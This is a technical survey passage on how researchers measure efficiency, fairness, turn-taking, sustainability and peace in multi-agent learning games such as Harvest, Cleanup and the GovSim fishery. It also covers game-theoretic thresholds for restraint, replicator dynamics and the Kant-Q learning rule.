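Several older measures from economics and philosophy combine how much a group earns with how evenly its members share it. The simplest is the lowest return, min(R₁, …, R_N), which follows the philosopher John Rawls's idea of prioritizing those who benefit least. Woodgate and colleagues use it in simulated berry harvests. Nash welfare, named after the mathematician John Nash, is the product of all the returns, R₁ × R₂ × … × R_N. Sen welfare, based on the work of the economist Amartya Sen, is the total return multiplied by equality. Michailidis and colleagues use Sen welfare to compare plans for public transport.

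The table applies these measures to five imaginary groups of four agents. For Nash welfare, it shows the fourth root of the product, which makes the numbers smaller without changing the ranking.

| Returns | Total | Equality | Lowest return | Nash welfare | Sen welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200, 5, 5, 5 | 215 | 0.32 | 5 | 12.6 | 69 |
| 60, 60, 60, 0 | 180 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 135 |
| 60, 50, 30, 20 | 160 | 0.78 | 20 | 36.6 | 125 |
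| 30, 30, 30, 30 | 120 | 1 | 30 | 30 | 120 |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 40 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 40 |

The group with one very rich agent has the highest total. Sen welfare is highest for the group in which three agents do well and one gets nothing, which might be a Cleanup group with a single unpaid cleaner. Nash welfare is zero for that group, because it multiplies the returns and one of them is zero. It is highest for the group with returns of 60, 50, 30 and 20. The lowest return is highest in the group where everyone has 30. Equality is the same for that group as for the one where everyone has 10, and it ranks both above the group with 60, 50, 30 and 20, where even the poorest agent has 20.

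Sen welfare can be high even when the cleaner's return is zero, because it is a weighted sum of the returns and a large enough gain for the other agents can outweigh the zero. With four agents, the weights are 7/4, 5/4, 3/4 and 1/4, from the poorest agent to the richest, so an extra apple for the poorest counts seven times as much as one for the richest. The weighted sum also works with negative returns. For two agents the weights are 3/2 and 1/2, so returns of 30 and −20 give −15. Multiplying the total of 10 by the equality of −1.5 gives the same answer, even though the equality score makes no sense on its own.

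Alpha-fair welfare is a family of measures with an adjustable concern for the poorest. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, took it from research on sharing network bandwidth. It applies a function to each return and adds up the results:

W = Σᵢ Rᵢ^(1−α) / (1 − α), or W = Σᵢ ln Rᵢ when α = 1

With α at 0, the measure is the total return. With α at 1, it is the sum of the logarithms of the returns, which gives the same ranking as Nash welfare because that sum is the logarithm of their product. As α approaches infinity, only the lowest return matters. A small extra reward to an agent with return R raises the measure in proportion to R^(−α). An extra apple for an agent that has 10 therefore counts about four times as much as one for an agent that has 40 when α is 1, and about sixteen times as much when α is 2.

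Higher values of α favour groups further down the table. The rich agent's group comes first when α is 0, the group with the unpaid cleaner when α is 0.25, the group with 60, 50, 30 and 20 when α is from 0.5 to 3, and the group where everyone has 30 when α is 4. Choosing α therefore means deciding how much total harvest to give up for the sake of the poorest, and neither mathematics nor simulation can settle that.

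Alpha-fair welfare needs positive returns once α reaches 1, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Xu and colleagues therefore add a constant to each agent's expected return, but the size of the constant can change which outcome ranks first. With α at 1, adding 1 to each return in the table leaves 60, 50, 30 and 20 in first place, while adding 100 puts 60, 60, 60 and 0 first.

Some comparisons don't depend on any of these choices. Michailidis and colleagues use the Lorenz dominance test, which sorts each group's returns from lowest to highest and compares their running totals. For returns of 60, 50, 30 and 20, the running totals are 20, 50, 100 and 160. For the group where everyone has 10, they are 10, 20, 30 and 40. The first group's totals are higher at every point, so it dominates the second, and it also ranks higher on the total, the lowest return, Nash welfare and Sen welfare.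 Often, though, neither group dominates. Returns of 8 and 0 have running totals of 0 and 8, while returns of 3 and 4 have 3 and 7, so the first group is behind at the first point and ahead at the second.

### Measuring whether agents take turns

None of the measures above takes account of who got what when. Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *The Coordination Gap*, proposed six alternation measures that do, and tested them in a game about bear cubs and a jar of honey. In each round, a cub that reaches the jar alone gets the full reward. If several but not all of the cubs arrive together, each of them gets a small fixed share. If all the cubs arrive together, none gets anything. The ideal is perfect alternation, in which each of the *n* cubs wins alone exactly once in any *n* consecutive rounds.

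The measures score every window of *n* consecutive rounds and average the scores. One of the stricter versions divides the number of agents with exactly one solo win in the window by the number of times any agent reached the jar. If two agents, A and B, win in the order ABABABAB, every two-round window contains one win each, and the score is 1. In ABBAABBA, both agents again win four times, but only four of the seven windows contain a win for each, so the score is 4/7. The score for AAAABBBB is 1/7, although all three sequences have an equality of 1.

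Scoring every window is slow for large groups. *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) introduces a faster measure called rotational periodicity, which averages two scores for each agent. The first compares the agent's average wait between wins with the ideal of *n* − 1 rounds, and the second compares its number of wins with an equal share. Computing rotational periodicity for ten agents took 0.7 seconds instead of 13, and it ranked the tested configurations in almost the same order.

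The results show that a measure based only on final returns can be misleading. After training, five Q-learning agents had a reward fairness (the average return divided by the highest) of 0.96, but their rotational periodicity was only 0.09, compared with 0.46 for agents acting at random. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that conventional metrics conceal the failure to coordinate. That is true of reward fairness, but efficiency did show a problem, because the trained agents earned only 46% of the possible reward and the random ones 73%. The comparison with random play was essential, since random agents also had a reward fairness of 0.95.

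These measures suit games with one prize per round. In an orchard, several agents can pick apples at the same time, so researchers would first have to decide what counts as a turn, such as a period of sole control over a room. An arrangement can also be good without scoring high, for example if each agent permanently keeps its own equally productive territory and nobody needs to take turns.

### Whether researchers agree on what to measure

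*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) found that researchers studying mixed motives all used the total return but had "little consensus" on how to measure cooperation. Several papers also measured equality and sustainability. Many other measures, such as the amount of waste cleared in Cleanup or how often agents gave each other gifts, applied to only one game or method. Du and colleagues called for general metrics that would make results comparable.

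Papers from 2026 suggest that this is still only partly achieved. The total and the Gini coefficient are now commonly reported. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, *Beyond Scalar Rewards* and *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) use all four of the 2017 metrics. Xu and colleagues train their agents on alpha-fair welfare but report their main results as total apples and the Gini coefficient. The network study of common-pool resources reports average resources, the Gini coefficient and the share of agents that cooperate.

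Papers agree on little beyond this core. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* also records whether both players do better than they could have without interacting. A very unequal deal can pass this test as long as both gain. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) focuses on individuals rather than groups and defines cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve mutual gains across many different partners and settings. An agent could do well by that standard and still belong to a group with low equality.

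*Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) returns to a single weighted score, which combines five GovSim metrics. Survival time, survival rate and overuse are each weighted 2/8, and total gain and equality 1/8 each. In a group of five, equality falls from 1 to its minimum of 0.2 if one agent takes everything. This drop lowers the score by only 0.1 out of 1, which a group could offset by raising its survival rate by 40 percentage points.

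## Measuring sustainability and peace

Efficiency and equality depend only on agents' returns, the total reward each collects over an episode, so two groups can score the same on both even if one still has a healthy orchard and the other has a bare one. Of the other two metrics from 2017, sustainability depends on when agents collect their rewards, and peace depends on how long they spend in time-outs.

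### The timing of rewards

The formula for sustainability is

S = (t₁ + t₂ + … + t_N) / N

where *tᵢ* is the average time step at which agent *i* receives a positive reward. An agent that eats apples at steps 100, 300 and 800 has an average of 400. Perolat and colleagues average these times over the agents, and then over episodes.

In an episode of 1,000 steps, agents that harvest at a steady rate get a sustainability score of about 500. If they strip the map in the first 200 steps and nothing grows back, they score about 100. The metric detects this kind of collapse well because agents that quickly strip the map collect all their rewards early.

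The sustainability score depends on the length of the episode. Episodes in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* last 250 steps, so steady harvesting gives about 125. A score of 200 would mean a late harvest in that game but an early one in a 1,000-step game. Dividing the score by the number of steps would remove this dependence, but the paper keeps the 2017 formula. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (Caftory, Zemach and colleagues, 2026) keeps it too. That paper uses such metrics to rank whole episodes, trains a model on the rankings to predict rewards, and then trains agents on those rewards.

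*Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) describes sustainability as the extent to which rewards continue throughout an episode. The formula doesn't quite measure that, because it gives the average time of the rewards, not their spread. In a 1,000-step episode, an agent that eats 50 apples in the first ten steps and 50 in the last ten scores about 500, the same as one that eats an apple every ten steps.

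### What the timing leaves out

A higher sustainability score is not always better. If a group leaves the orchard alone for 900 steps and strips it in the last 100, it scores about 950, almost twice the score of the steady harvesters, although it has destroyed the orchard and missed most of the regrowth. Untrained agents can also score well, because they find apples only by chance and so harvest slowly.

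Each agent's average also has the same weight, however little the agent ate. Suppose one of two agents eats 99 apples in the first 200 steps, at an average time of 100, and the other eats a single apple at step 900. Sustainability is 500, the same as if both had harvested steadily. Averaging over apples instead of agents would give 108, which better reflects that almost all the apples were eaten early.

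An agent that never receives a reward has no average reward time, and the formula doesn't specify how to handle it. Suppose half the agents harvest steadily through a 1,000-step episode and the rest get nothing. Sustainability is 500 if researchers leave out the agents with no rewards, and 250 if they count them as zeros. The choice matters most in very unequal groups, where some agents may go a whole episode without an apple.

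Small changes to the rewards can also distort the sustainability metric, because the formula counts every step with a reward above zero. In the Harvest game of *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, agents lose 0.01 points per step. One of the study's reward changes shrinks all rewards towards zero and adds 0.001. Once the penalty shrinks below 0.001, an agent earns a positive reward even for standing still, so sustainability would be about 125 whatever the group did. Calculating the metric from the original rewards avoids this.

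### Counting the apples that are left

None of these calculations includes the stock, which a sustainable harvest is supposed to preserve. Guo and colleagues measure it directly in SocialJax by counting the apples that remain on the map. On the open Commons Harvest map, agents that learned from their own rewards left an average of 0.91 apples, while agents that learned from the group's total reward left 23.68.

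A third set of agents was trained only on the others' rewards. They left the most apples, 37.67, but their return was about 255, compared with 420 for the agents trained on the group's total. Guo and colleagues explain that such agents may leave apples for others to pick, and that the count stays high even if nobody harvests. A high apple count can therefore result from either good management or a lack of harvesting.

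The isolated patch of five apple sites from the 2017 game shows how the measures differ. The table assumes that one agent has the patch to itself for 1,000 steps and spends no time walking.

| What the agent does | Apples eaten | Average time of reward | Apples standing on average | Apples left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eats all five at once | 5 | 3 | about 0 | 0 |
| Keeps one standing | about 40 | about 455 | about 1 | 1 |
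| Keeps three standing | about 100 | about 490 | about 3 | 3 |
| Eats nothing until the last five steps | 5 | 998 | about 5 | 0 |
| Never eats | 0 | none | 5 | 5 |

Keeping three apples standing is by far the best of these policies for the agent, but it ranks first only on the number of apples eaten. Waiting until the last five steps to eat gets the best timing score and keeps the patch full for almost the whole episode, yet it yields no more apples than eating everything at once. The result also depends on when researchers count the remaining apples, since waiting scores very well on the average stock but very badly on the final stock.

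A count for the whole map can also hide local losses. In an orchard with four patches, 20 apples might mean that each patch has five, or that one dense patch has 20 and the other three are gone for the rest of the episode. Regrowth would be very different in the two cases, since an empty site needs apples nearby to regrow. Counting the patches that still have apples would distinguish them.

### Survival time and over-usage

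The GovSim lake has only one stock, so collapse is easier to identify. Piatti and colleagues define survival time as the number of months the stock stays above 5 tons, and survival rate as the share of runs that last all 12 months. These measures are easy to interpret, but a group that catches no fish gets a perfect score on both.

Survival measures can also be perfect when the stock is shrinking, as long as it shrinks slowly enough. Suppose the agents catch 55% of the fish every month. The remaining 45% double, so the stock falls by a tenth each month, from 100 tons to 90, then 81. Ignoring rounding, 28 tons are left after 12 months. The group has a perfect survival time even though it overfished every month and lost almost three-quarters of the stock. Its total catch is about 395 tons, well short of the 600 it could have caught sustainably.

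*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) measures survival time until either the resource collapses or the first agent starves. Under this definition, a group scores lower if it protects its resource by letting a member starve. But a short survival time could then mean either that the resource collapsed or that an agent starved while the resource was still plentiful, so researchers would have to report which happened.

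Piatti and colleagues describe over-usage as the percentage of individual actions that exceed the sustainability threshold, which is half the stock. Their printed formula compares each agent's catch with the threshold for the whole group. When the lake is full at 100 tons, an agent must take more than 50 tons to count as overusing it, so five agents could take 20 tons each and empty the lake with an over-usage of zero.

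The published results don't seem to follow that formula. If a group empties the lake in the first month, at most one of the five agents can have taken more than half of it, so over-usage cannot exceed 20%. The Claude 3 Haiku groups always emptied the lake in the first month, but their reported over-usage is 35.7%.

A more sensible comparison would be with an equal share of the threshold, or 10 tons each from a full lake. Even then, over-usage would measure how many catches were too large, not how much damage they did. If five agents each take 11 tons a month, every catch is too large and over-usage is 100%, but the lake lasts until the fourth month. If one agent takes 60 tons and the others take 10 each, over-usage is only 20%, but the lake is empty immediately. The amount by which the group's catch exceeds the threshold is a better measure of the damage. It is 5 tons in the first month of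 the first case and 50 tons in the second.

Survival time and over-usage also rank some groups in opposite order in the 2024 results. Groups of Qwen-110B agents, which run on a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, kept the resource going for 4.5 months on average and had an over-usage of 47%. Groups that used Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, lasted only one month but had a lower over-usage of 20%.

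Some papers use "sustainability" to mean something else. *Phi-Actor-Critic* (2026) defines its "Sustainability Index" as the total return multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient. This is the same as Sen welfare, and it doesn't depend on when rewards are collected or how much of the resource remains. Agents that strip an orchard in the first 50 steps and divide 120 apples evenly therefore get an index of 120, while agents that keep their orchard healthy and divide 110 apples evenly get 110.

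### Why timing is a poor guide in Cleanup

Wang and colleagues reported sustainability for Harvest but not for Cleanup, where they judged it "not meaningful". They didn't give a reason, but a possible one, based on the games' rules, is that eating apples too early reduces later growth only in Harvest. In Cleanup, growth depends on how clean the river is, not on how many apples are left.

Early rewards can even be a sign of success, because they mean somebody cleaned the river promptly. If one group starts cleaning at once and harvests steadily from step 50 to the end, its sustainability is about 525. Another group that ignores the river until shortly before step 800, and harvests only after that, scores about 900 despite wasting most of the episode.

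The timing of rewards still provides some information. A group that cleans once and then lets waste build up again might harvest only from step 50 to step 250 and score about 150, a low score that correctly reflects its failure to maintain the river. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* uses the metric for Cleanup as well, on the grounds that later rewards mean resources remained available for longer, but a late average can also come from a late start.

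Measuring the cleaning is more informative. Guo and colleagues count the water tiles that agents clean, although more cleaning does not always bring more apples. Agents trained on the group's total reward cleaned about 110 tiles and earned a return of 970, while agents that exchanged part of their rewards with each other cleaned about 107 tiles and earned 1,780. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* applies its equality formula to the agents' labour, so a score of 0 means that one agent does all the work and 1 means that everyone does the same amount. This score reveals free-riding, but five agents that each clean a single tile get a perfect score even if the river remains too dirty for apples to grow. Tracking how much of the river is free of waste would be the closest equivalent to counting apples in Harvest.

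### Time-outs and the peace metric

Peace is the average number of agents that are not in a time-out:

P = (N × T − time-out steps) / T

*N* is the number of agents, *T* is the number of steps in the episode, and the time-out steps are summed over all agents. Suppose 12 agents play for 1,000 steps, and 120 tags each remove an agent for 25 steps. The agents spend 3,000 of their 12,000 steps in time-outs, so peace is (12,000 − 3,000) / 1,000 = 9.

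The 2017 version therefore runs from 0 to *N*. A score of 5 means perfect peace in a group of five, but in a group of 12 it means that seven agents are missing at any given time. Caftory and colleagues also divide by *N*, which puts every group on a scale from 0 to 1 and turns the score of 9 into 0.75. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, also from 2026, uses the older scale, so readers have to check which version a paper uses.

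Even on the same scale, peace depends on the length of the time-out. If each tag removed its target for 50 steps, as in Melting Pot's version of Cleanup, the same 120 tags would give a peace score of 6 instead of 9, even though the agents would be no more aggressive.

### Conflicts that peace hides

The peace measure fails most clearly when deterrence succeeds. Suppose an agent tags everyone who enters its room until the others learn to stay away. Peace then rises to its maximum because the agent no longer has to tag anyone, but the threat still keeps the others out. The score would be the same if they had all agreed to share the room. To detect territories, Perolat and colleagues also measured how widely each agent moved around the map. In an experiment where only one of 12 agents could tag, that agent stayed within a smaller area and collected more apples than the rest.

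Peace also doesn't count missed shots, so agents that fire all the time and never hit anybody get a perfect score. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, one of the games requires two hits to remove a rival, so a single hit isn't counted either. Counting shots would capture these attempts, but it would also include shots fired at random. The agents in the 2017 study still chose a random action 10% of the time late in training, and one of their eight actions was to fire. Even if they had learned never to fire deliberately, 12 agents would have fired about 150 random shots per episode.

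Because peace is an average over the group, it also doesn't show who the victims are. Suppose the others tag the same agent every time it returns, for a total of 40 tags. That agent misses almost the whole episode, but peace is still 11 out of 12, or 0.92. Peace would also be 11 if the 40 tags were spread evenly across the group and each agent missed about 83 steps. Reporting the smallest number of steps that any agent spent in the game would distinguish the two cases.

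Fines don't remove players from the game, so the peace score is always perfect in games that use them. Wang and colleagues instead count how often players fine each other. This works for their version of Harvest, but a tag there is not equivalent to a tag in the 2017 game. A fined player loses the equivalent of 50 apples, while an agent that harvests an apple every 10 steps misses out on only about two and a half during a 25-step time-out. Players who rarely fine each other may therefore do far more harm than players who often give each other time-outs.

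### Is "peace" a fair name?

The name "peace" is defensible because, in the 2017 game, the beam is the only direct way for one agent to harm another, and it works without the target's consent. Time-outs are therefore a simple record of the successful use of force. When peace fell late in training while sustainability rose, agents were shooting others to keep them away from apples.

But the metric measures only the effects of force, whatever its purpose. Demir and colleagues describe peace as the degree to which agents' policies show defecting behaviour. That treats every tag as a failure to cooperate, but in the partnership version of Commons Harvest, where two agents have to guard a room together, tagging an intruder is part of cooperating.

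Tagging can also be a punishment for taking too much. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, note that an agent that dislikes falling behind has a reason to tag agents that take more. The lasting communities that Ostrom studied also relied on penalties. A time-out lowers the peace score by the same amount whether the tagged agent was about to eat the last apple in a patch or was harvesting carefully and got in a greedier agent's way.

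The name "peace" also obscures how the metric relates to the harvest. Because *P* is the average number of agents in the game, a fall from 12 to 9 means that, on average, a quarter of the agents are not there to harvest. This reduces pressure on the apples even if the remaining agents show no restraint. Calling the metric "average number of active agents" would make clear why apples can remain plentiful in a violent group.

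## What mathematical analysis predicts for learners in a commons

An agent that leaves fish in a shared lake gives up part of its catch now for a share of a larger stock later. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much the agent values the future, how many others share the lake, and what they do. Researchers can derive these relationships mathematically for small games.

### How patient a fisher has to be

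The GovSim fishery is simple enough to solve exactly. The calculation here is an illustration derived from the game's rules, not a published result. It assumes that fishing never ends, because a known last month undermines restraint. If month 12 were the last, everyone would have a reason to empty the lake then, so any fish left in month 11 would just be caught a month later. The same reasoning applies to every earlier month.

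Suppose *N* agents share a full lake with stock *S*. The sustainable catch is half the stock, so an equal share is *S*/(2*N*), or 10 tons for five agents. Suppose also that all the agents but one take 1/(2*N*) of the stock every month. The last agent can compare two plans:

1. If it takes the same share every month, its discounted return is *S*/(2*N*) × (1 + γ + γ² + …), which equals *S*/(2*N*) × 1/(1 − γ).
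2. If it empties the lake, it gets everything the others leave. They take (*N* − 1)/(2*N*) of the stock, so it gets *S* × (*N* + 1)/(2*N*) once and nothing afterwards. With five agents, that is 60 tons.

Restraint is at least as good when 1/(1 − γ) ≥ *N* + 1, which rearranges to

γ ≥ N / (N + 1)

A sole owner needs a discount factor of at least 1/2, an agent in a group of five needs 5/6, and an agent in a group of 200 needs about 0.995.

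Overfishing by a small amount gives the same threshold. Taking one extra ton now lowers next month's stock by two tons. The others take a fixed fraction of the stock, so they catch (*N* − 1)/*N* tons less, and the agent must catch 1 + 1/*N* tons less to restore the lake. In effect, a ton left in the water gives the agent a monthly return of 100% if it has the lake to itself, 20% if it shares with four others, and 0.5% if it shares with 199. The agent should take everything if it needs a higher return to wait a month, and nothing extra otherwise.

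Threats to overfish in return cannot lower the threshold, because an agent that has emptied the lake has no future catch to lose. Patience doesn't guarantee restraint either. If the others empty the lake in the first month, an agent that holds back saves no fish, so emptying the lake is an equilibrium at any discount factor. Above the threshold, an agent's only reason to overfish is therefore fear that the others will, as in the stag hunt.

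### Turning learning into equations

Learners work out how to respond to other players by trial and error, in small, noisy steps. Researchers analyze this process by replacing the steps with equations that describe their average effect.

The replicator equation comes from the study of evolution, where strategies that pay better than average spread through a population. If *x* is the share of the population that cooperates, then

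dx/dt = x(1 − x) × (payoff from cooperating − payoff from defecting)

Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016), in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, analyze a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. When a fraction *x* of the population cooperates, a cooperator earns 3*x* on average and a defector earns 4*x* + 1, so d*x*/d*t* is −*x*(1 − *x*)(1 + *x*). This is negative for every mixed population, so cooperation dies out even if 99% cooperate at the start.

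The same equation describes some individual learners if *x* stands for one agent's probability of cooperating. Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin proved this for one of the simplest reinforcement rules, but their result and most later ones concerned games with fixed payoffs, which leave out the changing stock of fish. Barfuss, Donges and Kurths (2018), in *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games*, extended the approach to games with several states. In their version, agents play many steps without changing their behaviour, average what they have experienced, and only then update. As the number of steps between updates goes to infinity, chance averages out and the rule becomes

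new probability of an action ∝ old probability × exp(αβδ)

Here δ is the temporal-difference error, the new estimate of the action's value minus the old one. The learning rate α sets the size of each correction, and β sets how strongly the agent favours actions with higher estimates. When αβ is 0.1 and the error is 1 higher for restraint than for the only other action, an agent that was equally likely to choose either raises its probability of restraint from 0.5 to about 0.525.

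Such equations don't always lead to a resting point. Barfuss and colleagues tried them on a two-state version of matching pennies, in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Q-learners with a low learning rate settled on choosing at random. Q-learners that had a high learning rate and heavily discounted future rewards cycled, and actor-critic learners often moved chaotically. The derivation also assumes that no state is permanent. But an empty lake stays empty, and a bare patch of orchard stays bare until the next episode, so the equations don't directly cover the collapse that matters most in a commons.

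### When the resource changes the incentives

Weitz and colleagues added a second equation for the resource. Its state *n* runs from 0 (depleted) to 1 (full) and changes at the rate

dn/dt = n(1 − n) × (θx − (1 − x))

where θ is the strength of cooperators' repairs relative to defectors' damage. With θ at 2, the resource recovers whenever more than a third of the population cooperates.

The payoffs depend on *n*. When the resource is full, they are those of the prisoner's dilemma above, but when it is depleted, they are swapped so that cooperating always gives the higher payoff. A possible example is bacteria that spend energy making a nutrient, which may have an advantage when the nutrient is scarce but lose out to free-riders when it is plentiful. Cooperators spread when the resource is depleted and restore it. Defectors then spread and deplete it again, and the cycle repeats. Weitz and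 colleagues call this an oscillating tragedy of the commons.

With the swapped payoffs, the system repeats the same loop forever. With other payoffs, it may swing ever closer to the extremes or settle at an intermediate level, depending on two ratios. The defection ratio applies when the environment is full, and is the advantage of defecting against a defector divided by the advantage of defecting against a cooperator. The cooperation ratio applies when the environment is depleted, and is the advantage of cooperating against a defector divided by the advantage of cooperating against a cooperator. The swings grow if the defection ratio is larger than the cooperation ratio (for example, 0.50 and 0.17) and die down if it is smaller (0.33 and 0.63). A bigger reward for cooperating among defectors when the resource is depleted therefore helps to avert the tragedy. If defecting always has the higher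 payoff, even when the resource is depleted, the population ends up with no cooperators and a depleted resource.

In later models, the resource has its own dynamics. According to *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games* (2026), Tilman and colleagues extended the approach to resources that renew themselves, decay or have tipping points. *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks* gives the example of a fishery, where the relative reward of intensive fishing depends on the number of fish, which in turn depends on how many boats fish intensively.

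These models track how common each strategy is. *An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback* (Wang, Hua and Liu, 2026) replaced the strategies with Q-learners but kept the swapped payoffs and a θ of 2. The learners settled at an intermediate level instead of cycling forever, possibly because each one kept choosing its lower-valued action some of the time. When the resource was made to respond 100 times faster, it fell to zero in the first round of learning. The agents then learned to cooperate, but too late for the resource to recover.

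Weitz and colleagues had found that the speed of the feedback did not affect the long-run outcome. The difference comes from how the models treat depletion. In the Weitz model, the resource can approach zero but never reach it, so cooperators always have something to restore. In a commons with a point of no return, learners have to learn to hold back before the resource reaches that point.

Wang, Hua and Liu also reversed the feedback, so that cooperation brought higher payoffs when the resource was plentiful. Populations that started with few cooperators and a poor resource depleted it, while those with a good enough start reached high cooperation and a plentiful resource. Under these conditions, predicting the result requires knowing the starting point as well as the learning rule and the payoffs.

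### What patience can and cannot do

In the fishery, enough patience always makes restraint worthwhile against restrained partners, but this does not hold in every game. *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy* (Barfuss, Donges and colleagues, 2020) studies a public good whose contributors risk a collapse of their environment. It finds that concern for the future can turn the tragedy into a coordination problem, in which agents do best to cooperate if enough others do, and then into a "comedy", in which cooperating is best whatever the others do. Whether it does depends on how severe the collapse is, how quickly it comes and how many agents are involved, and in some cases even strong concern for the future is not enough.

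*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for whether a plan that specifies what each agent does in every situation is stable. The test compares the discounted return of each possible action, assuming everyone follows the plan afterwards. If the planned action is strictly the best for every agent in every situation, the plan is stable, meaning that Q-learners or actor-critic learners already close to it will return to it after a small disturbance.

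The environmental game has two agents and two states, productive and degraded. An agent that cooperates loses *c* and gives its partner a benefit, which is *b*_A in the productive state and the smaller *b*_B in the degraded one. The next round is productive if both cooperate and degraded if either defects. An agent that defects once keeps *c* now, but its benefit in the next round falls from *b*_A to *b*_B. If both cooperate in that round, the productive state returns, so the loss lasts only one round. Discounted by γ, it is γ(*b*_A − *b*_B), and cooperation is stable if this is more than *c*.

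The table gives this condition and three others, with the lowest discount factor that each implies. In the repeated game, agents cooperate after making the same choice and defect after making different ones. In the reputation game, *q* is the probability of knowing a partner's reputation. In the group game, *k* agents contribute to a common pot, which is multiplied by *r*_A in a productive state or *r*_B in a degraded one before they share it equally.

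| Source of future rewards | Condition for stable cooperation | Example values | γ must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated meetings | γ > c / (b − c) | b = 5, c = 1 | 0.25 |
| Reputation | γq > c / b | b = 5, c = 1, q = 0.9 | 0.22 |
| Shared environment, two agents | γ > c / (b_A − b_B) | b_A = 5, b_B = 2, c = 1 | 0.33 |
| Shared environment, group | k < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B) | r_A = 2.8, r_B = 1.2, k = 4 | 0.75 |

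With these values, no discount factor can make unconditional cooperation stable in a group of five, because the right-hand side of the last condition never exceeds 4.4. A lone defector in a group of *k* degrades the environment with probability only 1/*k*, and the group can repair the damage in a single round. In the fishery, repairing the damage always requires the agent to give up more fish than it gained by causing it, so a patient enough agent has a reason to limit its catch in a group of any size.

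Geng and colleagues also ran simulations in which agents initially preferred to defect. The agents learned to cooperate in all four settings, although less often in the larger groups. The discount factor was 0.999 in each case, far above the thresholds in the table, so these runs show what very patient agents can learn but are a weak test of the thresholds.

The agents could leave defection because they learned from small samples. Always defecting is also a stable plan in several of these games, but with 64 interactions between updates, random errors in the agents' estimates sometimes make cooperation look better. These errors shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, and in a stag hunt, agents with large samples kept defecting. The deterministic equations assume infinitely large samples, so agents that followed them could not leave defection this way.

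*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations of the prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation was highest when players both looked far ahead and had a low learning rate, meaning they retained much of their past experience. Players who quickly overwrote their experience ended up defecting.

### Kant-Q and its fishery

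The thresholds above follow from assuming that each agent acts in its own interest, given how the others behave. The economist John Roemer proposed a different rule, in which each agent chooses the action it would want everybody to take. If all players would choose the same action under this rule, that action is a Kantian equilibrium, named after the philosopher Immanuel Kant. In the prisoner's dilemma, the Kantian equilibrium is to cooperate.

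*Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) builds this question into Q-learning. Each agent keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the return it would get if everybody took action *a* in state *s*. After each step it observes its own reward, the next state and a "match bit", which is 1 if all the agents took the same action and 0 otherwise. The agent makes the usual Q-learning update if the bit is 1 and otherwise leaves its estimates unchanged.

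Updating only when all agents take the same action avoids a difficulty for independent learners, which is that each agent's learning problem changes as the others learn. When everyone takes the same action in a symmetric game, the expected reward and the chances of each next state depend only on the rules, not on what the other agents have learned. The others affect how often an agent updates but not what it learns on average. Each agent is therefore solving a fixed, single-agent problem, and the standard convergence proof for Q-learning applies as long as every combination of state and common action keeps occurring. All the agents arrive at the same estimates, and if each state has a single best common action, they eventually agree on it.

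The requirement that every common action keeps occurring is hard to meet. In the fishery, agents choose from eight catches between 0 and 50 tons. If five agents each act at random half the time, the chance that they all pick a particular catch that none of them currently prefers is (1/16)⁵ at a given step, or about one in a million, and training lasts only a million steps. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore also tested shared exploration, in which the agents agree on a random seed beforehand and so make the same random choice at every step of training.

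The fishery follows GovSim's rules, with a lake of 20 tons per agent and a discount factor of 0.9. The table shows how groups of five trained agents did over 12 months, averaged over five training runs. Over-usage is the share of monthly catches that exceeded an equal share of the sustainable total. The team-reward agents learned from the group's average reward instead of their own.

| Agents | Months survived | Catch per agent | Equality | Over-usage |
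|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kant-Q, shared exploration | 12.0 | 120 tons | 1.00 | 0% |
| Kant-Q, independent exploration | 5.4 | 50 tons | 0.95 | 62% |
| Independent Q-learners | 1.0 | 20 tons | 0.90 | 99% |
| Team reward, 10% random actions in training | 12.0 | 113 tons | 0.70 | 16% |
| Team reward, 50% random actions in training | 12.0 | 2 tons | 0.84 | 0% |

Kant-Q with shared exploration reached the best sustainable result, and did so with 200 agents too. The more successful team-reward agents learned roughly how much the group should catch, but their reward did not depend on how they divided the catch, and they settled on an unequal split. The other team-reward agents kept the lake full by catching almost nothing. They had trained with partners that often took too much at random, and probably learned to make up for it.

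Shared exploration explains much of the fishery result. When all the agents make the same random choice at every step, the match bit is always 1, and Kant-Q makes the same updates as an ordinary Q-learner. Independent Q-learners with a shared seed should therefore learn the same policy as Kant-Q, but the ones in the table explored separately. The match rule itself made a difference in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where both kinds of agent explored separately. Kant-Q learned to always cooperate and earned 3 per round, while independent Q-learners always defected and earned 1.

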